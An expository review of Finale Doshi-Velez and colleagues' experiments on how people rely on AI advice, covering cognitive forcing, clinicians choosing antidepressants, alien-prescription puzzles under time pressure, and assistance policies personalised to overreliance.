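# Finale Doshi-Velez's research on AI-assisted decision-making and human reliance

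## AI advice, overreliance and the research before 2023

Finale Doshi-Velez is a computer scientist at Harvard University whose work on machine learning includes models that predict how patients will fare on antidepressants. With Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard colleague who studies how people use computers, and later with Siddharth Swaroop and Zana Buçinca, she has run experiments on how AI advice affects human decisions. The experiments examine whether people decide more accurately or faster with the advice, when they follow wrong advice, and whether they learn from it. Broadly, the researchers have found that no single form of assistance suits everybody. Some people copy the AI's mistakes much more than others do. Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and Doshi-Velez (2023) found in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that time pressure changes the benefits and drawbacks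 of each form of assistance. People also learn more from explanations that address their own likely mistake than from explanations that only justify the AI's choice.

In the standard arrangement, an AI system recommends an answer, usually with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. The person may see the recommendation before deciding anything (AI-before), or only after giving a first answer, which they may then change (AI-after). Doctors use such systems for diagnosis, and judges use them for bail decisions. Researchers expected a person using an AI system to do better than either alone, because people and machines tend to fail on different cases. The explanation was supposed to help the person spot the machine's errors, so that they could keep its good answers and replace the bad ones.

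Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person gives the same answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Human-AI complementarity means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of ten yes-or-no decisions on which the AI is right seven times. Appropriate reliance would make all ten decisions correct. If the person alone would get six right, complementarity would require only eight correct decisions.

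| What the person does | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all ten recommendations | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 7 |
| Rejects all ten | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 3 |
| Accepts the seven right ones and two wrong ones | 2 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 8 |
| Accepts four right ones and no wrong ones | 0 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 7 |

A person can copy two of the AI's three mistakes and still achieve complementarity, but someone who avoids all three and rejects three correct recommendations only matches the AI's accuracy.

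### Cognitive forcing

In practice, complementarity was rare. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reviewed earlier experiments on loan defaults, fake reviews and medical treatment in *To Trust or to Think*, and noted that people with an AI typically did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Explanations had not solved this problem. They suspected that people seldom study explanations, because checking each one takes effort, and instead act on a rough impression of how good the AI is. The mere presence of an explanation may improve that impression.

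One study tested a remedy for overreliance borrowed from medicine, the cognitive forcing function. This is an intervention at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out, that interrupts quick thinking and makes a person work through the case. The study analysed answers from 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour, choosing each time from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates.

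The study had six conditions, and each participant worked under two of them. One gave no AI help. Two showed the recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the other three, the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it (the AI-after arrangement).

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once found the right ingredient in 8 per cent of meals, compared with 49 per cent of the same meals for people without any AI. The forcing designs raised that 8 per cent figure to 27 per cent and cut the overreliance rate for this step from 64 to 48 per cent. On the full task, which also required the best replacement, the overreliance rate went from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

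Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. Across all the meals, they found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it, far below the AI's 75 per cent. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which alone should have raised the total by nearly five points. The total rose by only one point, which suggests that participants did worse with forcing on meals where the AI was right.

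The forcing designs lowered satisfaction on fewer measures than later summaries suggest. Participants rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but average trust and preference did not fall significantly. A correlation gives clearer evidence of dissatisfaction. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Decision quality improved only where the AI had erred, though *To Trust or to Think* is often remembered as showing a simple exchange of comfort for quality. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the method to AI-assisted writing, describes the earlier paper that way.

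The researchers also split the participants in half by Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the upper half, forcing cut the overreliance rate for finding the ingredient from 77 to 57 per cent. In the lower half, the fall from 50 to 37 per cent was not significant, and neither was the improvement on the full task. Trust and preference fell significantly only in the upper half, the group that gained most. Buçinca and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive assistance, which would use the forcing designs only when a model predicts that they will improve the final decision. Much of the later work with Doshi-Velez is an attempt to build such assistance.

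### Clinicians and antidepressants

Doshi-Velez was not an author of the cognitive forcing paper. Her own studies from the same year concern doctors. Choosing an antidepressant is largely trial and error, and about a third of patients have not recovered after trying up to four drugs, so a model that could predict which drug will work for which patient would be useful. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), which she wrote with Gajos and four others, reports an experiment on whether clinicians would use such a model well.

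The team gave 220 clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, 17 short patient descriptions each. Five came without advice, and twelve came with a simulated recommendation. Five expert psychopharmacologists had scored 24 drugs for every patient as 0, 0.5 or 1, and they judged eight of the recommendations good and four bad. The recommendations appeared with no explanation, a placebo sentence with no real content, four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction (a feature-based explanation), or experts' rules of thumb for prescribing. The researchers presented each recommendation as the work of a different model to discourage clinicians from settling on one opinion of the AI.

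Clinicians scored 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with recommendations, while the simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself. With bad recommendations, the clinicians' score fell to 0.299, and to 0.262 when a feature-based explanation was included. With good recommendations, it rose to 0.384, which was not significantly better than with no advice. Their confidence hardly changed, so they do not seem to have noticed when the advice misled them.

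Jacobs and colleagues stressed the danger of overreliance, and the drop to 0.262 is good evidence for it. But the same figures are evidence of even more underreliance. Every good recommendation was worth a full point, so an average of 0.384 means that clinicians took it at most about 38 per cent of the time. The clinicians who knew the most about machine learning were the least likely to choose the recommended drug. Those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose it in 5 per cent of cases, against 34 per cent among those with no familiarity. Accuracy also fell slightly as familiarity increased.

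Other clinical experiments have had different results. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), 32 physicians chose treatments for invented myeloma patients. When a model's prediction conflicted with trial data, most of them moved towards the prediction, often before looking at how the model had been validated. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), AI information and recommendations improved decisions about life-saving interventions even though some of the recommendations were wrong. In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues object to the format of such experiments and include the antidepressant experiment among their examples. In a real clinic, a doctor who receives doubtful advice can order a test or bring the patient back early, but a study that records only which drug the doctor picked won't capture either response.

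Doshi-Velez and Gajos had also asked doctors what they wanted from AI. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021), the researchers interviewed ten primary care providers about a mock-up of an antidepressant tool, redesigned it, and tested the new version with eight providers, four of whom had taken part before. Each session lasted half an hour, longer than the average American primary care appointment of about 20 minutes.

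The clinicians rarely mentioned trust unless the interviewers raised it. They had no time to judge an AI anew for each patient, and expected to decide once whether the tool was any good, based on clinical trials, a medical society's endorsement or their colleagues' experience. One clinician found the chart of features behind each prediction "a little random", and the redesign replaced it with a link to the model's validation. The clinicians did want reasons for surprising output, such as a suggested drug that they would not normally consider or a prediction that an apparently ordinary patient was likely to abandon treatment. The researchers concluded that explanations should be available on demand and should show how a recommendation differs from existing guidelines.

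These eighteen interviews at a single medical centre are evidence only of what doctors say they want. They do expose a difficulty for cognitive forcing, which works by making people take longer over a decision, because the clinicians had no extra time.

### What an overreliance rate measures

Researchers do not agree on how to count reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three schemes for counting it. The schemes differ, for example, when a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong. The traditional scheme, which compares only the advice with the final answer, counts this as overreliance. A scheme from 2023 leaves the case out because the advice changed nothing. The third scheme, which is rarer, labels it "detrimental reliance".

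Doshi-Velez's experiments measure overreliance in the traditional way, so the rate can include cases where people matched the AI's wrong answer by coincidence. In the meal experiment, people without AI missed the right ingredient about half the time on the meals where the AI erred, so some of those counted as following the AI might have made the same mistake without it.

A deeper objection comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. A person deciding whether to take advice cannot know that it is right, only how likely it is to be right, and the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges them by the outcome. It also leads to contradictions. If a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, they would have gained by relying on it more, yet researchers (the antidepressant study is one of the citations) trace the loss to people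 accepting bad advice. Guo and her co-authors define the reliance level as a probability:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The appropriate level is the γ of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Overreliance is a γ above that level. Write R for the ideal decision-maker's score, B for the score that people actually achieve, and Rᵐ for the best score possible at people's actual level of reliance. The shortfall then splits in two:

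R − B = (R − Rᵐ) + (Rᵐ − B)

Guo and colleagues split the loss from imperfect use of AI advice into two parts. One part comes from accepting advice too often or too seldom. The other, the discrimination loss, comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. They applied this split to an earlier experiment that used questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers who ran that experiment had suspected that explanations made people overrely on the AI. People did accept the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused very little loss, and nearly all of the total was discrimination loss.

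In the meal experiment, someone who could not tell when the AI was wrong would have done best to accept all its advice. They would have found the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, well above participants' accuracy in any condition, but their overreliance rate would have been 100 per cent. A low overreliance rate therefore can't be judged a success without also knowing how often the person accepted good advice. Accuracy alone can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that an intervention can raise accuracy by making people accept more of a good AI's advice, without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

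Guo's measure requires the person's own answer before the advice appears. Schoeffer and his co-authors object that many real decisions have no such step, and that a first answer can anchor the second. So when the AI's advice comes first, a plain overreliance rate may be the best figure available. The rate is safer as a description of how people behave than as a measure of how well they decide, and Doshi-Velez and her colleagues largely went on to use it as a description.

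### The later papers and their authors

The authorship of the later papers varies, and Doshi-Velez did not write all of them.

- 2023, presented in March 2024 at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI): the time-pressure experiments, by Siddharth Swaroop, Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and Finale Doshi-Velez.
- 2024, preprint: a study of offline reinforcement learning, which derives a rule for choosing assistance from recorded interactions, by Zana Buçinca, Siddharth Swaroop, Amanda Paluch, Susan Murphy and Krzysztof Gajos. Doshi-Velez is not an author.
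- 2025, IUI: the study that adapts assistance to a person's overreliance rate, by Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and Doshi-Velez.
- 2025, the CHI conference on human-computer interaction: the study of contrastive explanations, which say why one option is better than a particular alternative, by Buçinca, Swaroop, Paluch, Doshi-Velez and Gajos.

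## Experiments on AI advice under time pressure, 2023 to 2024

Doshi-Velez and her colleagues began to measure decision time alongside accuracy, with settings such as emergency rooms in mind. They wanted to know how much accuracy each form of assistance gains or loses for each change in decision time, which is its accuracy-time tradeoff. In *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez (2023) reported pilot studies with about 20 people each. Compared with no help, AI-before saved 13 seconds a question and left accuracy unchanged, while AI-after added nine seconds but raised accuracy on hard questions by 17 percentage points. The samples were too small for significance tests, but the results suggested that the best form of assistance depends on the question. Swaroop and colleagues, now including Gajos, then ran two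 larger experiments on how time pressure changes the tradeoff.

### The alien-prescription task

Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of observed symptoms and its own treatment plan, a set of rules that linked symptoms to medicines. Some rules led to an intermediate symptom, which other rules used. Participants had to choose one medicine whose rule the alien satisfied. If two medicines qualified, the one that used more of the observed symptoms was better.

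One alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Four of the eight rules in its treatment plan matter:

- Shortness of breath, seizures, brain fog or neck pain leads to broken bones.
- Seizures, shortness of breath, brain fog or confusion leads to low blood pressure.
- Migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers.
- Broken bones or seizures, together with thirst and either vomiting or aching joints, call for vitamins.

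Brain fog alone triggers both broken bones and low blood pressure. The alien therefore meets all the conditions for tranquilizers, which are the best choice because they use four of its five observed symptoms: migraine, thirst, bloating and, through low blood pressure, brain fog. Vitamins are correct but suboptimal because they use only three: brain fog, thirst and vomiting. The other three medicines on offer all require symptoms the alien lacks.

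Participants scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for a suboptimal one and 0 for a wrong one, and their accuracy was their average score. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a suboptimal one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so its accuracy was 0.6 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.70. Its explanation gave an intermediate symptom that led to the recommended medicine, such as low blood pressure. The researchers made the AI's first two recommendations good because early mistakes can put people off an AI for the rest of a session.

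Suboptimal recommendations are especially tempting. A participant whose AI recommends vitamins can quickly confirm that vitamins work, but has to check the other medicines to discover that tranquilizers are better. Hard questions looked much like easy ones but required more of this checking. The overreliance rate in these experiments therefore counts suboptimal recommendations as well as wrong ones. It also includes coincidental matches. In the pilots, the rate for AI-after was 14 per cent even though no participant ever switched to a suboptimal or wrong recommendation, because some had reached the same answer before they saw the AI's.

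The researchers assigned each participant to one of four conditions. The No-AI group worked without help, and the AI-before and AI-after groups each had one form of assistance throughout. The Mixed group received no help, AI-before or AI-after at random on each question. The researchers created time pressure with two on-screen timers. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero. In AI-after, participants then had a suggested 20 seconds to revise their first answer. Nothing happened when the time for an alien ran out, so participants could ignore the limit. Sessions without time pressure were just as long but showed no timers.

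### Switching the pressure on and off

In the first experiment, 159 people on Prolific, a site for paid online studies, completed four five-minute blocks, with timers on in alternate blocks. The AI-before group was faster than the AI-after group with or without timers. Under time pressure, the Mixed group was less accurate (0.65) than the AI-before group (0.72) or the AI-after group (0.75). The researchers had expected time pressure to increase overreliance in the AI-before group, but the overreliance rate rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, which was not significant.

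Alternating blocks with and without timers had made the comparison less clear. People who began without timers worked slowly at first, but after a block under time pressure they kept up the faster pace without timers. Practice could also explain some of this, since everyone had solved more puzzles by then. But in the second experiment, where people in the unpressured groups never saw a timer, those with AI-before took 76 seconds a question, compared with 48 in the first experiment's unpressured blocks. Both sessions lasted 20 minutes, so practice is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

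### Separate groups

Each of the 316 participants in the second experiment worked for one 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none.

| Condition | Accuracy, no pressure | Seconds per question, no pressure | Overreliance rate, no pressure | Accuracy, pressure | Seconds per question, pressure | Overreliance rate, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
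| AI-before | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.44 |

Without time pressure, the three AI groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or overreliance. Under pressure, the AI-before group was significantly faster than the other two and overrelied significantly more, while accuracy remained similar. The AI-before group's overreliance rate rose from 0.41 without pressure to 0.59 with it, and this time the rise was significant.

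The AI-before group copied many more flawed recommendations than the AI-after group (a rate of 0.59 versus 0.44) but lost almost no accuracy. Only about 40 in every 100 recommendations were flawed, so the difference amounts to about six questions per 100, and on some of those the copied medicine still earned half a point. AI-after may also have had a drawback that the overreliance rate does not measure. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) found that delaying advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance but also led people to disregard correct advice more often.

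The averages allow a rough calculation of how many points each form of assistance would earn in 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds:

- AI-before, under pressure: (1,200 ÷ 41) × 0.74 ≈ 21.7
- AI-after, under pressure: (1,200 ÷ 55) × 0.76 ≈ 16.6
- AI-before, no pressure: (1,200 ÷ 76) × 0.77 ≈ 12.2
- AI-after, no pressure: (1,200 ÷ 79) × 0.79 ≈ 12.0

These totals are calculated from the group means; the researchers did not report them. They suggest that AI-before scores about 30 per cent higher than AI-after when people are hurried, and barely higher when they are not.

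Counting points this way heavily rewards speed, though. Someone who copied every recommendation and spent ten seconds on each would earn 84 points despite an accuracy of only 0.70. The calculation suits work where leaving a patient untreated is as bad as giving them the wrong medicine. Where a wrong medicine does serious harm, accuracy per patient matters more, and AI-before had no advantage on that measure.

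### The scarcity effect

A system that adapts its assistance will sometimes withhold advice, and this can change how people respond to the advice they do get. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked online workers to predict how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. One group of 200 received an algorithm's advice on randomly selected cases, so some people saw it more often than others. The less often people saw advice, the more likely they were to adopt it exactly (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen called this the scarcity effect. They suspected that people get used to constant advice and value rare advice more, but their experiment did not test the cause.

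If scarce advice is more persuasive, people may also follow it more readily when it is wrong. Swaroop and colleagues looked for this effect in the Mixed group of their second experiment, who saw AI-before on about a third of the questions. These people overrelied on AI-before significantly more than the group who had it every time, but only when there were no timers. The researchers think time pressure had already increased reliance, so scarcity could not increase it further.

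The evidence that the effect disappears is weak. At the average pace, a Mixed participant under pressure answered about 22 questions. About seven of these used AI-before, and about three of those seven had flawed recommendations. With so few per person, a modest scarcity effect could easily go undetected. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller effect might appear under milder pressure.

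The experiment with alien puzzles also showed no scarcity effect for AI-after, whereas Noti and Chen had found one among participants who likewise made their own predictions before seeing any advice. The alien puzzles took close to a minute each, compared with about ten seconds for a prediction about a defendant. People may trust their own answer more when they have worked longer on it.

### Overreliers and not-overreliers

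Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by overreliance rate, calling the upper half overreliers and the lower half not-overreliers. The labels are relative, so an overrelier is someone who matched more of the AI's flawed answers than most other participants did.

People tended to keep the same label during a session. In the second experiment, a person's label in the first ten minutes predicted their label in the last ten, both with and without time pressure (p < 0.0001 in both cases). The prediction is weaker than the p-values may suggest, since with two equal groups, the reported test statistics imply that about two-thirds of people kept their label, compared with half by chance.

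The researchers describe overreliance as an individual trait, but skill could produce the same pattern. Someone who is good at the puzzles will find the best medicine, and so disagree with bad advice, in both halves of a session. The first experiment also suggests that whether someone is classed as overreliant depends on the circumstances. Behaviour in the first block predicted overreliance in the next three when that block had timers (p = 0.006), but not when it had none (p = 0.64). Data on how someone works without time pressure may therefore be of little use to a system for predicting how they will behave under it.

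Swaroop and colleagues hoped to identify overreliers in advance, so participants first answered short questionnaires on Need for Cognition, the "Big Five" personality traits and how well they perform under time pressure. None of these predicted the overreliance group at the usual level of significance, though self-rated performance under pressure came closest (p = 0.051). The paper's correlation coefficients do not fit their p-values, so they cannot be used to judge the strength of any link. Need for Cognition had mattered in the earlier meal experiment. The researchers suggest that a game-like puzzle may motivate even people who do not usually enjoy effortful thinking, and that a few questions measure personality only roughly. A system can instead estimate a person's overreliance rate as they work.

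### Who does better than the AI?

The not-overreliers appeared to achieve human-AI complementarity. In all three AI conditions, with and without time pressure, they were significantly more accurate than both the No-AI group and the AI alone. Overreliers were never significantly more accurate than both. Under pressure, they did better than people without AI but not significantly better than the AI.

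This result is partly due to how the researchers formed the groups. Anyone who matches a flawed recommendation loses at least half a point, so sorting people by overreliance also sorts them by accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, assigning the labels from the first half of the session and measuring accuracy in the second half. The pattern held, except that without time pressure, not-overreliers using AI-before were no longer significantly more accurate than the No-AI group (p = 0.06).

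The second analysis avoids counting the same mistakes twice, but it does not remove differences in skill. The No-AI group saw no recommendations, so the researchers could not sort its members by overreliance. They therefore compared the more successful half of the assisted participants with unassisted people of every ability. Some not-overreliers might have scored above 0.70 without help, but the researchers could not check this because nobody in the AI-before or AI-after groups tried the puzzles alone.

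Whole-group averages are better evidence of complementarity because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. In the second experiment, every AI group averaged between 0.73 and 0.79, even with overreliers included, compared with 0.70 for the AI alone and 0.66 and 0.51 for the No-AI groups.

Distinguishing overreliers from not-overreliers is more useful for deciding whom to slow down. Among Mixed participants under time pressure, overreliers scored 55 per cent on hard questions with AI-before and 70 per cent with AI-after, but took longer with AI-after. On easy questions, AI-before was quicker and about as accurate. Not-overreliers did about as well on hard questions with either, and were faster with AI-before. These results suggest giving AI-after to overreliers on hard questions and AI-before in most other cases.

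The improvement from 55 to 70 per cent is based on little data. If the three AI groups were equal in size, it comes from about two dozen overreliers, who each saw only three or four hard questions with each form of assistance. The researchers presented the analysis as exploratory and tested personalised policies in a new experiment in 2025.

### Time pressure in other experiments

Two experiments by other groups, which *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* compares with this one, suggest why time pressure might affect AI-before and AI-after differently. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of each task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people for their own answer first, and those with more time were more willing to change it to the AI's. In both experiments, hurried people stayed closer to whichever answer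 came first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The anchor is the AI's answer in AI-before and the person's own in AI-after.

Anchoring fits the sharp rise in overreliance in the alien experiment's AI-before condition. It fits the AI-after results less well, because anchoring on one's own answer should have reduced overreliance under time pressure, but the rate rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.44.

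The participants in all these experiments were laypeople. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

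This measure counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, even a change away from the AI's figure, so hasty and erratic estimates could raise it. In a separate analysis that accounted for direction, participants also gave the AI more weight under time pressure (0.48 versus 0.41).

The most worrying kind of error, in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, was equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, or about 7 per cent. Under time pressure, these estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. The experts' estimates were still more accurate overall with the AI than without it.

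### Puzzles and real decisions

Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that solving puzzles about aliens is very different from making decisions in an emergency room. Doctors draw on knowledge that is not on the screen, and their mistakes can harm patients. The AI's explanations were also unusually easy to check. Because the puzzles were unfamiliar, participants may have thought carefully from the start, which would leave less for AI-after to improve.

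The problem is common in this field. Raees, Khan and colleagues argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (2026) that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decision-making. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), people with no stake or experience in a task put in less effort and behave differently from its real users. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants making diagnoses with AI support took longer when the stakes were higher. Participants in the alien experiment may therefore have been fast with AI-before partly because a wrong prescription mattered so little.

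The alien task avoids a common fault because it never asks laypeople to act on medical or legal knowledge they lack. It also let the researchers control each question's difficulty and each recommendation's quality, which they could not have done in a hospital. The pathology results make it more plausible that time pressure increases experts' reliance on AI too. The results do not show whether experts should see advice before or after deciding, since Rosbach and colleagues did not compare the two.

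In the trauma experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 clinicians listened to a description of an injured child while a clock ran down, and the AI's recommendations appeared only when the description ended. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which a recommendation was due, the clinician answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. A hospital using AI-after in such a setting would have to make clinicians wait for the advice or find a way to deliver it sooner.

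## Adapting the assistance to people who overrely, 2025

The 2024 results suggested that overreliers and not-overreliers need different kinds of help, but the researchers noticed this only after collecting the data. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested the idea on new participants. A system that adapts to overreliance has to quickly identify who overrelies and then choose assistance that helps them. Both experiments used 20-minute sessions of the alien-prescription task, with timers on throughout and a simulated AI whose accuracy was again about 0.70.

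### Probe questions

Calculating someone's overreliance rate requires knowing which of the AI's answers were wrong, and outside a laboratory this is usually unknown. The researchers' solution was to include probe questions, which have known answers, and show deliberately wrong AI advice on them to see whether the person follows it.

In the first experiment, 147 people on Prolific received a probe on every fourth question, starting with the third, for the first ten minutes. Each person saw only one of four kinds of probe, which were either easy or hard and either AI-before or AI-after. The researchers then checked how well the probes predicted who belonged to the more overreliant half.

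Two probes, which people reached after about six minutes, classified them with 92 per cent accuracy. Easy probes worked better than hard ones (p = 0.015). The researchers had predicted this because almost anyone may follow bad advice on a hard question. They had also expected AI-before probes to work better than AI-after probes, but found no significant difference. Easy AI-after probes did best by a small margin.

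The accuracy stayed at 92 per cent when the researchers added Need for Cognition, openness to experience, response time and general reliance on the AI. Overreliers scored lower on the two personality measures, Need for Cognition and openness, in the first experiment, but not significantly so in the second. A questionnaire on willingness to consider different opinions, used only in the second experiment, looks more promising (p < 0.001).

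The 92 per cent figure probably overstates how well probes predict later behaviour. The paper's introduction describes it as accuracy on subsequent questions, but the methods section defines overreliers by their behaviour over the whole first ten minutes, probes included. At the average pace, participants would have seen about seven flawed recommendations in that time, including the two probes used for the prediction. The figure also appears to come from the best kind of probe, which only about 37 people saw, and the researchers report no test on people whose answers were not used to build the model. In the 2024 data, only about two-thirds of people kept the same label in both halves of a session.

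A label may go out of date over longer periods. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people overrelied on an AI more as they used it repeatedly, even though each use was brief.

A probe, like the labels in the 2024 experiments, may partly measure skill. Effort also seems to matter, since overreliers in both experiments reported trying less hard than the others.

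### The personalised policy

The assistance policy depends on whether the person is an overrelier, whether the AI is certain of its answer, and whether the question is easy or hard. These factors combine into eight possible situations.

| Person | AI | Question | Assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-overrelier | Certain | Easy | AI-after |
| Not-overrelier | Certain | Hard | AI-before |
| Not-overrelier | Uncertain | Easy | AI-before |
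| Not-overrelier | Uncertain | Hard | AI-before |
| Overrelier | Certain | Easy | AI-before |
| Overrelier | Certain | Hard | AI-before |
| Overrelier | Uncertain | Easy | No AI |
| Overrelier | Uncertain | Hard | No AI |

The researchers derived the policy from the Mixed group in the second 2024 experiment, whose members had worked with all three forms of assistance. For each situation, they chose the form with significantly higher accuracy or, if two were about equally accurate, the quicker one. Where neither comparison gave a clear answer, they used off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. They did this by resampling the scores each participant had already earned with each form of assistance.

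Some of these choices are based on very little data. Under time pressure, a Mixed participant would have seen only about two hard questions with a wrong recommendation, less than one for each form of assistance.

The 2024 results suggested AI-after for overreliers on hard questions, but the new policy never gives it to them. It shows them the AI's answer immediately when the AI is certain and withholds the answer when the AI is uncertain. Not-overreliers also see uncertain advice, because they tend to check it, and ruling out a wrong medicine can help them find the right one.

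### The effect on accuracy and time

The second half of the first experiment included a small trial of the personalised policy. Overreliers scored 0.04 higher than the AI under this policy and 0.03 lower than the AI under AI-before throughout, but the sample was too small for a firm result (p = 0.08 across the three policies tested).

The second experiment had 526 participants. They received random assistance until they had answered two easy AI-after probes, and the researchers then assigned them to one of four policies. The personalised policy followed the table above. The "maladaptive" policy gave each person the assistance meant for the other group. The third policy used AI-before on every question, and the fourth chose the assistance at random each time. Accuracy here is the person's average score minus the AI's.

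| Policy | Overreliers: accuracy | Overreliers: seconds | Not-overreliers: accuracy | Not-overreliers: seconds | Everyone: accuracy | Everyone: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.03 | 32.5 | 0.05 | 50.6 | 0.04 | 42.2 |
| Maladaptive | −0.03 | 37.5 | 0.08 | 39.8 | 0.03 | 38.7 |
| AI-before | −0.03 | 31.0 | 0.09 | 43.5 | 0.04 | 38.1 |
| Random | −0.10 | 39.1 | 0.09 | 48.6 | 0.00 | 44.1 |

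Overreliers were significantly more accurate with the personalised policy than with any other. But across all participants, the policies did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.11), and giving everyone AI-before did as well as personalising. Not-overreliers were no more accurate with the policy meant for them, and they were significantly slower with it than with AI-before or the policy meant for overreliers.

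### Verifying, ignoring or copying the AI

The researchers had not expected not-overreliers to slow down, since this had not happened in the first experiment. To explain it, they looked at how people responded to two kinds of flawed advice, suboptimal medicines and wrong ones. Someone who often accepts suboptimal medicines but rarely wrong ones is probably verifying the AI's advice by checking that the recommended medicine works, without going on to look for a better one. Someone who accepts both kinds is copying the AI, and someone who accepts neither is probably ignoring it.

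| Not-overreliers in the second half of the session | Overreliance rate, suboptimal advice | Overreliance rate, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, all policies | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Experiment 2, random | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Experiment 2, personalised | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Experiment 2, maladaptive | 0.61 | Not shown |

In the first experiment, people had ten minutes of random assistance before the policy changed, and most seem to have learned to verify. In the second, the policy changed after about six minutes. With the personalised policy, some people then verified, some copied and some ignored the AI, and those who ignored it were much slower than the rest. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that people learn a way of using the AI from the early assistance and keep it when the assistance changes.

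This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the two experiments differed in other ways that could together account for some of the rise to 0.41. The second experiment identified not-overreliers from two probes instead of ten minutes of answers, so that group probably included more people who tended to copy. Also, when the advice was wrong, the personalised policy always showed it before the person answered, whereas the random policy sometimes showed it afterwards.

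If the explanation is right, a policy needs to account for the assistance a person has already had, but the 2025 policy treats each question separately. The researchers suggest including that history through reinforcement learning, the approach in Buçinca's later work.

### Would one rule do for everyone?

Not-overreliers scored higher and answered faster with the policy meant for overreliers than with their own. They scored 0.08 above the AI instead of 0.05, and took 39.8 seconds per question instead of 50.6. They also rated the AI as significantly more helpful under that policy than under any other. The same policy was best for overreliers, so its rule of showing the AI's answer only when the AI is certain might work for everyone.

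Weighting the results by the size of the two groups gives this rule an estimated gain of about 0.06 over the AI at 37 seconds a question. The personalised policy achieved 0.04 at 42 seconds. A single rule would also need no probes.

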